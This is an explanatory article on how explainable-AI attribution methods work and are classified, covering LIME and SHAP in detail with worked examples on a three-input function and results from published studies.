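# Explainable AI attribution methods (LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and LRP) and how they are classified

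## What attribution methods compute and how they are sorted

Attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a single input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to that output. The scored parts might be pixels or patches when a model labels a photograph "dog", or entries such as income and age when it rates a loan application. These methods belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of such models understandable to people. The four best known are LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

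### Networks, target scores and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple steps arranged in layers. Each step multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples, after which the weights stay fixed. A large network has millions of weights and no readable rules, so people want a separate explanation of its outputs.

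Input features are the numbers that go into the model. Each column in a table is a feature, as is each word in a text. For images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) counts every pixel position in every colour channel as one input variable, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input variables.

A classifier produces one score for each class it can recognise, and a final softmax step usually turns these scores into probabilities. An attribution method explains a single number, the target score. In the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this is the score of one class before the softmax, also called the logit. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the correct class as the usual choice,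 while *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses the class that the model predicted, because the correct label is not available in real use. The choice matters only when the model is wrong, because the method then explains either the score of the wrong class that the model predicted or the score of the correct class.

Many methods rely on the gradient, which is the list of partial derivatives of the target score with respect to each feature. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw a saliency map, an image that is brightest at the pixels where a small change would alter the class score most.

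The gradient generally doesn't show how much each input contributed to the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar in the second raises the prediction far more. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would supply $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second $10,000.

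In a nonlinear model, the gradient can even be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and increasing it from 0 has raised the output from 0 to 1.

### Attributions and other explanations

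Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a network F and an input x = (x1, ..., xn), relative to a reference input x′. It is a vector (a1, ..., an), where the score ai is the contribution of feature xi to the output F(x). A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it. An image's scores can be arranged in its shape and coloured, often red for positive and blue for negative, to give a heatmap.

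The definition does not specify what "contribution" means, and each method defines it differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so a heatmap means little unless the reader knows which assumptions produced it.

Attribution is one of several kinds of explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation as the closest input that the model labels differently, such as the same loan application with a slightly higher income. An example-based explanation presents similar cases. Another option is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes falling rule lists, in which a doctor reads if-then rules from the top and the estimated risk drops with each rule. Attribution methods, by contrast, are post hoc, meaning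 that they explain a finished model without changing it.

An attribution is also not a causal claim about the world. Suppose a model estimates the risk of lung cancer from medical records, and a method gives a high score to nicotine-stained fingers. The score may be right about the model, but removing the stains would lower the model's estimate without changing the patient's lungs. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions support causal conclusions only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which seldom hold.

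### Baselines, masks and completeness

Measuring a feature's contribution requires comparing the model's actual output with its output when the feature is absent. A network has a fixed number of inputs and cannot run with one missing, so another value has to replace it. The baseline is the reference input that supplies these replacement values, such as a black image, a blurred copy of the picture or the average of the data.

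A mask assigns each unit of the input a 1, which keeps the unit, or a 0, which replaces it with its baseline value. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, for example, runs LIME with a target of 32 superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) and 256 random masks. For each mask, it sets the masked patches to zero and records the score of the predicted class.

With a black baseline, masking a pixel that is already black changes nothing. A method that removes single pixels will therefore assign zero attribution to the blackest parts of a black cat, even if the network relies on them.

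Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline:

a1 + a2 + ... + an = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness is also called "efficiency", "local accuracy" and "summation to delta". According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the property is valuable because it gives a meaning to the size and sign of each score: a score of 0.2 accounts for 0.2 of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues think it matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium computed from credit data. But completeness is a weak requirement, because it is only one equation for n unknowns. A method could satisfy it by assigning the entire change to one arbitrary feature.

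Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method only needs to run the model, masking inputs and observing how the output changes. A model-specific method uses the model's internals, such as gradients or the activity of particular layers. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP are model-agnostic, while Grad-CAM and LRP are model-specific. Ancona and colleagues report that masking methods can take hours for a single image because each mask requires another run of the network, whereas methods that work backwards from the output are faster because they score all features in one or a few passes.

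### Three questions for sorting the methods

Besides access, attribution methods differ mainly in three ways: the size of the unit that receives a score, whether a score belongs to one variable or to several jointly, and whether the explanation covers one prediction or the whole model.

A method's granularity is the size of the units it scores. A saliency map has a value for every pixel. LIME, on images, scores superpixels. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a grid inside the network. This grid is coarser than the image, so the heatmap has to be enlarged to fit, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Granularity can affect which region a map highlights as well as how sharp it looks. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one image with grey squares of various sizes and measured the effect on the output. Only the larger squares produced a map that centred on the main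 subject. A large square hides many pixels at once, while hiding any one of them may barely change the output.

A score for a large region gives the effect of hiding that region but doesn't show how the region combines with others. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a face, where hiding only one eye or only the mouth may barely lower a network's score, but hiding both may lower it a great deal. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) defines such an interaction as what a group of features contributes beyond the contributions of its members.

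Single-variable attribution scores each unit separately, while joint attribution gives one score to a set of units. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) makes the same distinction by classifying methods by order. First-order methods score single features, second-order methods score pairs, and higher-order methods score larger sets or sequences. LRP and SHAP are first-order methods in their standard forms.

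Surveys usually use "scope" to mean whether an explanation covers one prediction (local) or the model's behaviour in general (global), as *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) both do. LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and LRP are all local, since each starts from one input, but local scores can be combined into a global summary. According to *φ-Table* (2025), the common practice with SHAP is to average the absolute scores over many cases and rank the features by the result. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a feature that raises the output for half the cases and lowers it for the other half can rank near the top without any indication that its effect changes direction.

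The vocabulary is not quite settled. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) calls the "scope" of ordinary heatmaps limited because they score image patches one by one rather than jointly. In its example, a picture of a puma, the left and right whiskers together matter more than the most important single patch. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for the effect of a tiny change around the input and "global" for a contribution measured against a baseline. Both concern a single prediction, so a "global attribution" in their paper is a local explanation in the surveys' sense.

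### A small example: credit for a product

A function with three inputs is enough to show why the methods disagree:

F(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1 + x2·x3

Let the input be (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). The output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 3. The most obvious procedure removes one input at a time by setting it to its baseline value, and takes the drop in output as that input's score.

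| Input removed | Masked input | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| x2 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| x3 | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 |

The scores add up to 4, which is 1 more than the total to be attributed. The product x2·x3 contributes 1 to the output and becomes 0 when either factor is 0, so x2 and x3 each receive full credit for it and it is counted twice. The gradient at (1, 1, 1) is also 2, 1 and 1, so it doesn't fix the double counting.

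The total can also be too low. If we replace the product with the larger of x2 and x3, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the 1. Both therefore score zero, and the total is 2 when it should be 3. The eye and the mouth are in this situation, because each can partly substitute for the other.

No set of single scores can solve this problem, because one number per feature is not enough to describe the interactions. In the original example, removing x2 alone lowers the output by 1, and so does removing x3 alone, so each should score 1. But removing both lowers the output from 3 to 2, so the scores should also add up to 1, and they can't do both. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the five methods they compared, including a version of LRP, the scores can match the effect of removing every possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

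Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a way to split any output into the baseline output, the effects of individual variables and the effects of interactions. In this example, the baseline output is 0, x1 has an individual effect of 2, x2 and x3 have none, and the pair has an interaction effect of 1. Only the assignment of the interaction effect is open to dispute. A single-variable method has to divide it between x2 and x3, while a joint method can assign it to the pair.

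The baseline can also determine how credit is divided among the inputs. If it were (0, 1, 0), x2 would already have its baseline value, and removing one input at a time would give scores of 2, 0 and 1. These scores do add up to 3, and x3 gets all the credit for the product. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that fourteen methods differ essentially only in what shares of individual and interaction effects they assign to each input.

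## How LIME scores regions with a local linear model

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) masks many random combinations of units and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each unit's score is its weight in that linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?*, on the premise that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly around a single input.

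### The algorithm

LIME first divides the input into units that a person can understand, which may differ from the features the model uses. For text, the units are the distinct words, even if the model turns each word into a long list of numbers. For images, they are superpixels, which the standard software finds with quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*).

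LIME then draws random masks. For images, the software removes each superpixel with probability one half and fills each removed one with its average colour. For text, it deletes the removed words or replaces them with a placeholder. LIME runs the model on every masked input and records the target score, usually the probability of one class. These runs take most of the time. In 2016, explaining a random forest's prediction (a random forest averages many decision trees) with 5,000 masks took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one image label from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

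Each mask m receives a weight that depends on how close the masked input is to the original:

π(m) = exp(−D(m)² / σ²)

D(m) is the distance between the two, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The unmasked input has a weight of 1.

The linear model g predicts the output from the mask alone:

g(m) = b + w1·m1 + ... + wd·md

Here mi is the mask's entry for unit i. The loss is the weighted squared error of these predictions, where F(xm) is the output of the real model on the masked input:

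L(g) = Σ π(m) · (F(xm) − g(m))²

LIME chooses the g that minimises L(g) + Ω(g), where Ω(g) measures how complex the explanation is. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, Ω is zero if g uses at most K units and infinite if it uses more, so the reader sees at most K scores.

Finding the best K units exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them approximately with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty loosens, units enter the model one after another until there are K. LIME then recalculates the scores of those K units with a least-squares fit that keeps the mask weights but drops the penalty. By default, the image software skips this selection and fits all superpixels at once with ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights. It usually highlights the five superpixels with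 the highest positive scores.

### The product example

The function from the previous section, F = 2·x1 + x2·x3, has only eight masks, so LIME can use all of them. The input is again (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0). If every mask has the same weight and there is no penalty, the best linear fit has an intercept of −0.25 and scores of 2 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 0.5 for x3.

| Mask | F | Linear fit |
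|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.75 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.25 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2.75 |

With equal weights, each score is the average output when the input is present minus the average output when it is absent. For x2 these averages are 1.5 and 1, which gives 0.5. The fit is off by 0.25 on every mask, including the unmasked input, where it gives 2.75 and F gives 3.

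The three scores add up to 3, as completeness requires, but only because the masks are weighted equally. Suppose instead that the masks have proximity weights and that D² is the number of removed inputs. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME* that this is equivalent to keeping each input independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). In this example, the scores of x2 and x3 both equal that probability. At σ = 1 they are 0.73 each and the total is 3.46. As σ shrinks, they approach 1 and the total approaches 4, so LIME double counts in the same way as removing one input at a time.

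Equal weights don't guarantee completeness either. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 only when all the pixels of a certain shape are bright. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each superpixel scores about 1/2^(p−1). Two superpixels get 0.5 each, which adds up to the full output of 1, but three get 0.25 each, which adds up to only 0.75. LIME therefore lacks completeness in general, but KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, restores it by running the same kind of regression with different mask weights.

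LIME's scores are sensible on simple models. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that if the model is linear, a superpixel's score is exactly the sum of its pixels' contributions relative to the replacement colour. They also compare LIME with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. They measure agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top five superpixels, the index was 0.99 on a network with one hidden layer but only 0.35 on Inception V3, a much deeper network, where random choice would give about 0.05.

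### Tests on flawed and transparent models

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned quirks of this collection, such as its message headers, that would not help it classify other texts. The held-out posts had the same quirks, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

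The same paper checked the scores against a known answer by using two kinds of transparent model, decision trees and sparse logistic regression. The researchers trained them on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words that the models used. A procedure that removed the most influential word, then the next, did much worse on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in small models. But logistic regression is already close to the linear form that LIME fits, so the test provides little evidence about deep networks.

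In the best-known LIME experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

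| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. The study had no comparison group that only looked at the photographs a second time, so some of the change may come from the extra look. The flaw was also easy to show with superpixels, since snow fills whole regions of a picture.

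### Explaining a whole model with SP-LIME

A few local explanations can mislead if they all show the same behaviour. SP-LIME, from the same paper, selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across the data. SP stands for "submodular pick", after the mathematical property that makes the selection tractable.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every input in a collection and puts the absolute scores in a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. The overall importance of feature j is the square root of its column total:

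Ij = √(W1j + W2j + ... + Wnj)

The coverage of a set of inputs is the sum of Ij over all features that appear in at least one of their explanations. Each feature counts only once, so a second input with the same explanation adds nothing. SP-LIME repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage most, until it has as many explanations as the user is willing to read. This greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. SP-LIME needs features that recur across inputs, as words and table columns do. Superpixels don't recur from one photograph to the next, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the image version for later work.

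In a test of SP-LIME, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, chose between two newsgroup classifiers, the original and one trained on data with many of the misleading words removed. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new set of web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Each condition had 100 workers, who saw six-word explanations of six documents. They were good at identifying the better classifier in every condition and did best with SP-LIME. Even the simple word-removal procedure worked well, so much of the benefit came from seeing influential words at all.

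In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning improved the original classifier by marking words it should ignore. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers about eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. Inputs chosen by SP-LIME led to larger gains than inputs chosen at random.

### Different scores from repeated runs

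Because the masks are random, two runs of LIME on the same input can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples and five selected features each time. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations. Zhou et al. attribute part of this instability to Lasso, because when two features are almost equally good candidates, small differences between samples determine which one enters the model first.

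S-LIME aims to make LIME's feature lists more stable by adding a statistical test at each step of the selection. The test estimates whether a fresh set of samples would put the two leading candidates in the same order. If the answer is too uncertain, S-LIME calculates how many samples it would need, draws them and starts again. Its developers tested it on a network that predicts sepsis using 600 features from 24 hours of hospital records. Over 20 runs on each of two patients, the average Jaccard index between lists ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 for LIME and from 0.78 to 1 for S-LIME. The result shows that enough samples can make the lists stable, but S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, against a fixed 1,000 for LIME, and each sample requires a model run.

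*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses prior knowledge instead of more samples. It replaces LIME's regression with a Bayesian one, whose scores are a weighted average of a prior guess and the estimate from the new samples. The prior might come from Grad-CAM or from earlier explanations of similar inputs, and it dampens the random variation between runs because it stays the same. With no informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME.

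Zhao and colleagues also tested accuracy on two road-sign networks with planted backdoors, small patterns that force a wrong label. They used an imperfect backdoor detector as the prior and scored how well the highlighted area matched the true pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. BayLIME raised the score from 0.385 to 0.406 on one network and from 0.599 to 0.637 on the other. These gains are modest, and the researchers warn that a bad prior may make the explanation "consistently and robustly bad". Stability alone is weak evidence for any of these methods, since a procedure that always returned the same arbitrary scores would be perfectly stable.

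Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds LIME less stable than SHAP. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) compared them on business data with an index that penalises changes among the top-ranked features most heavily, and LIME scored lower in every comparison. Definitions of stability vary. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) holds the superpixels fixed and compares the rankings from repeated runs, which isolates the effect of random masks. *ABLE* (2025) also requires the explanation to change little when slight noise is added to the input. Checking a particular case need not take many runs, because the stability measure in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) changed little with the number of runs, apart from a mild distortion on one dataset at only five runs.

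### The choice of kernel width

Drawing more samples does not determine how large the neighbourhood around the input should be. In the product example, changing only the kernel width can move the score of x2 anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Zhao and colleagues know of no effective way to find the best width. Users usually try several widths and check whether the explanations make sense, which favours explanations they already expected. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant called OptiLIME, which automates the choice by balancing stability against the accuracy of the linear fit. This makes the choice repeatable, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

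Tan and colleagues argue that a narrow kernel also causes much of the instability. They calculate that, with 20 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.25, an image with half its superpixels masked has a weight of about 10^−70, and even one with a single superpixel masked has a weight of only about 10^−7. The penalty in the ridge regression then outweighs the data and pushes all the scores towards zero. Their fix, GLIME, draws masks close to the original more often and weights them all equally. It converges to the same scores with far fewer samples. On photographs, LIME's lists of the top 20 superpixels had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME's were stable with 200 to 400.

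The calculation depends on how the software measures distance. Tan and colleagues use the straight-line distance between masks, but Garreau and Mardaoui report that the image software uses cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the masks. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, with the same width of 0.25, gives the half-masked image a weight of about 0.5. Tiny weights can therefore explain the instability only where LIME uses straight-line distance.

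Another version of GLIME adds small random noise to the input and needs no baseline. Its scores have a different meaning, since they describe the effect of small changes to the input, and they become the gradient when there is very little noise. In one study, ten people rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's (3.37 versus 2.96 out of 5 for correct predictions). But they were rating how well the explanations matched their own intuition, and a faithful explanation of a strange model would not match it.

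### Unnatural masks and poor linear fits

A photograph with patches of flat colour is unlike anything in most training sets, and the patches may not hide much. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) use a picture that Inception V3 labels "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. When they replaced all but one of its 11 segments with their average colours, the probability was still 77%, probably because the visible outlines between segments still revealed the dog. When they painted the same segments black instead, the top two labels became "Siberian husky" at 59% and "chihuahua" at 17%. The output for a "missing" region therefore depends heavily on what replaces it.

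Some variants of LIME use more realistic replacements. For text, this can mean swapping a word for one of similar meaning. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses a method called LILI to fill the masked regions with photorealistic content. LILI's explanations were no more stable than those of ordinary LIME. Over ten runs on each of 100 images, agreement between the rankings averaged 0.852 for LILI and 0.889 for LIME, where 1 is complete agreement. Realistic replacements may still make the scores more meaningful, but they also add a second model whose output affects the result.

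The same dog picture shows how a linear fit can fail. LIME gave the two most important segments scores of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the top segment visible, the probability was 77%, and uncovering the other raised it to 81%. A linear model with those scores would predict a rise of 30 percentage points, not 4. The segments are largely interchangeable, and a linear model cannot represent that because it adds up separate effects. Ribeiro and colleagues point out another limit, which no choice of linear weights can overcome. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, the presence or absence of particular superpixels doesn't explain the label. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the masked samples and showing the user the result. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. In the product example with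 equal weights, R² is 0.95.

LIMEtree replaces the linear model with a regression tree. Each branch depends on whether one segment is visible, and each endpoint gives the predicted probabilities of several classes at once. A tree can represent interactions between segments, and Sokol and Flach show that under certain conditions it reproduces the model's outputs exactly. For the product example, a tree with six endpoints is enough. But an exact tree for dozens of interacting segments could be too large to read, and it doesn't reduce to one score per segment. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) also drops the linear assumption, and its HF-LIME had a significantly lower error than LIME on every tabular dataset and classifier in the comparison.

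### LIME on current models

LIME is model-agnostic, so it can explain a model whose internals are secret, provided the model returns a numerical score. But sending 1,000 queries to a large commercial model is a lot for one explanation. A chatbot's answer also has no single score to explain, so the user must first choose one, such as the probability of a particular word.

Much recent interest is in using large models as parts of LIME. Knab and colleagues describe DSEG-LIME, which divides images with Segment Anything, a large general-purpose model for outlining objects, so that the regions are closer to what people recognise. They also propose using language models to write more natural variations of a text, or to choose samples where LIME is most uncertain.

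A language model can also turn LIME's scores into prose, as in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which covers energy systems. In that paper, LIME's scores were very consistent for detecting equipment faults. For a neural network that predicted the energy use of buildings, the linear fit was poor, and the scores varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types. Readers who see the generated prose but not the quality of the fit could easily miss that difference.

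Few studies compare the fixes for LIME directly, so it is hard to choose among them. Knab and colleagues listed nearly 50 variants of LIME and found that half had no public code. Many of the papers they reviewed compared a new variant only with the original.

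## How SHAP divides a prediction among inputs

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) treats a model's output as the payout of a team game and divides it among the inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied the formula to regression models in 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko began using it to explain individual predictions in 2010. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the name SHAP, connected the formula to LIME and proposed faster ways to estimate it.

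### The Shapley value

The inputs are the players. A value function v assigns to every set S of players the model's output when only the inputs in S are present. In the running example, F = 2·x1 + x2·x3, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so an absent input takes the value 0. This gives v({x1}) = 2, v({x2}) = 0 and v({x2, x3}) = 1.

Suppose we add the inputs one at a time and credit each with the change in output it causes. Whichever of x2 and x3 we add first changes nothing, and the other gets full credit for their product. The Shapley value of an input is its average credit over all possible orders.

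| Order of arrival | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row adds up to 3 because its steps lead from the baseline output to the actual output. The averages therefore also add up to 3, and the product no longer counts twice.

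Many orders give an input the same credit, since only the set of inputs already present matters. Grouping the orders by that set gives the usual formula, where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain input i:

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. With three inputs, this probability is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one input and 1/3 for the set of two. Adding x2 to the empty set or to {x1} does not change the output, while adding it to {x3} or to {x1, x3} raises the output by 1. The score of x2 is therefore 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5.

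Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every possible game:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set. This is completeness.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any set scores zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores in those two.

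Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which also explains the 0.5. It uses games that pay 1 if all members of some set T are present and 0 otherwise. In each game, the dummy axiom gives inputs outside T a score of zero, while symmetry and efficiency give each member of T an equal share of the 1. Every value function that is zero when no inputs are present is a weighted sum of such games, so additivity determines its scores. The running example is 2 times the game for {x1} plus the game for {x2, x3}, so x1 scores 2, and x2 and x3 score 1/2 each. In effect, the Shapley value divides each interaction effect equally among the inputs that take part in it. The equal shares come from the symmetry axiom, and nothing inside the model confirms that they are right.

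LIME with equally weighted masks gave the same three scores, but the two methods differ once three inputs interact. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), equal-weight LIME gives each input 0.25, while the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Equal-weight LIME averages an input's contribution over all sets of the other inputs, an average game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value averages the contribution over all orders in which the inputs can be added.

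### The uniqueness result and what it leaves open

LIME's explanation is a constant plus one weight for each unit that is present. Lundberg and Lee call any method with an explanation of this form an additive feature attribution method, and they place six earlier methods in the class, including LIME and LRP. They prove that only one method in the class, the Shapley value, has the following three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness requires an input that is already absent to score zero. Consistency requires that an input's score not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every set as it did before.

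The theorem determines how to divide the payout of a game with a given value function, but the user still has to decide which game represents the model. That includes deciding what happens to an absent input, what counts as one input and which number to explain. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives an example of the last choice. If the output is a probability, adding up only some of the scores can produce a number below 0 or above 1. Explaining the log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability) avoids this, but few people can interpret a contribution to log odds.

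Lundberg and Lee also used two problems on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether people divide credit as the formula does. In the first, a sickness score was 5 for fever or cough alone, 2 for both together and 0 for neither, and 30 people divided the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, because each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second. In the second, 52 people divided $5 among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and been paid a dollar for each correct answer of the best man. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In both problems, the most common answer was much closer to SHAP than to the other methods. This is evidence that the Shapley value fits people's idea of fair division when they know the rules, but it has little bearing on whether the scores are right about a deep network, because people don't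 know the network's rules.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

The exact formula needs the output for all 2^n sets of inputs, which means 8 for three inputs and more than a million for 20. KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample of masks. It runs LIME's regression without the penalty on complexity and replaces LIME's proximity weights with this kernel:

π(m) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

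Here k is the number of inputs the mask keeps, and C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k inputs. Lundberg and Lee prove that this regression, fitted to all the masks, returns the exact Shapley values.

With three inputs, every mask that keeps one or two of them has a weight of 1/3. The empty and full masks have infinite weight, which means that the linear model must match the real outputs there exactly. In the running example, the constant must be 0 and the scores must add up to 3. Since x2 and x3 are interchangeable, both score s and x1 scores 3 − 2s. The squared errors on the other six masks add up to

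2·(2s − 1)² + 2·s² + 2·(1 − s)²

This is smallest at s = 0.5, which gives 2, 0.5 and 0.5 again. The fit is exact on the unmasked input but off by 0.5 on four masks, whereas LIME's equal-weight fit was off by 0.25 on all eight. Enforcing completeness thus makes KernelSHAP's fit worse on those four masks.

For larger n, the kernel gives much more weight to masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. With ten inputs, a mask that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to masks close to the original input. In practice, KernelSHAP draws masks with probabilities proportional to the kernel and then weights the drawn masks equally. Aas and colleagues point out that most of the matrix calculation doesn't depend on the input, so the software can do that part once and reuse the result for many predictions.

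An older approach draws random orders of arrival and averages each input's credit over them. This estimate is unbiased, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders. Lundberg and Lee compared it with KernelSHAP and LIME on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its inputs and one that used only 3 of its 100, repeating each estimate 200 times at each sample size. KernelSHAP needed fewer runs of the model than order sampling for similar accuracy. LIME's scores could differ substantially from the Shapley values. According to Sarpong and Commey, later work has measured the bias and variance of KernelSHAP's estimates and produced an unbiased version.

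### Faster versions for trees and networks

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for decision-tree models without sampling. A path through a tree tests only a few features, so most sets of inputs give the same result on that path. TreeSHAP moves down each tree, tracking the share of sets of each size that leads to each branch, and combines the results at the leaves. Sarpong and Commey give its running time as proportional to T·L·D² for T trees, each with L leaves and depth D. For 50 trees with 64 leaves and depth 6, that product is 115,200, while a model with 28 features has about 268 million sets of inputs.

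DeepSHAP quickly approximates SHAP values for neural networks. It adapts DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. For each small component of the network, DeepSHAP computes the Shapley value of each of the component's inputs and divides it by that input's change from its reference value. It then combines the resulting multipliers from the output back to the network's inputs using the chain rule, as if each component were linear.

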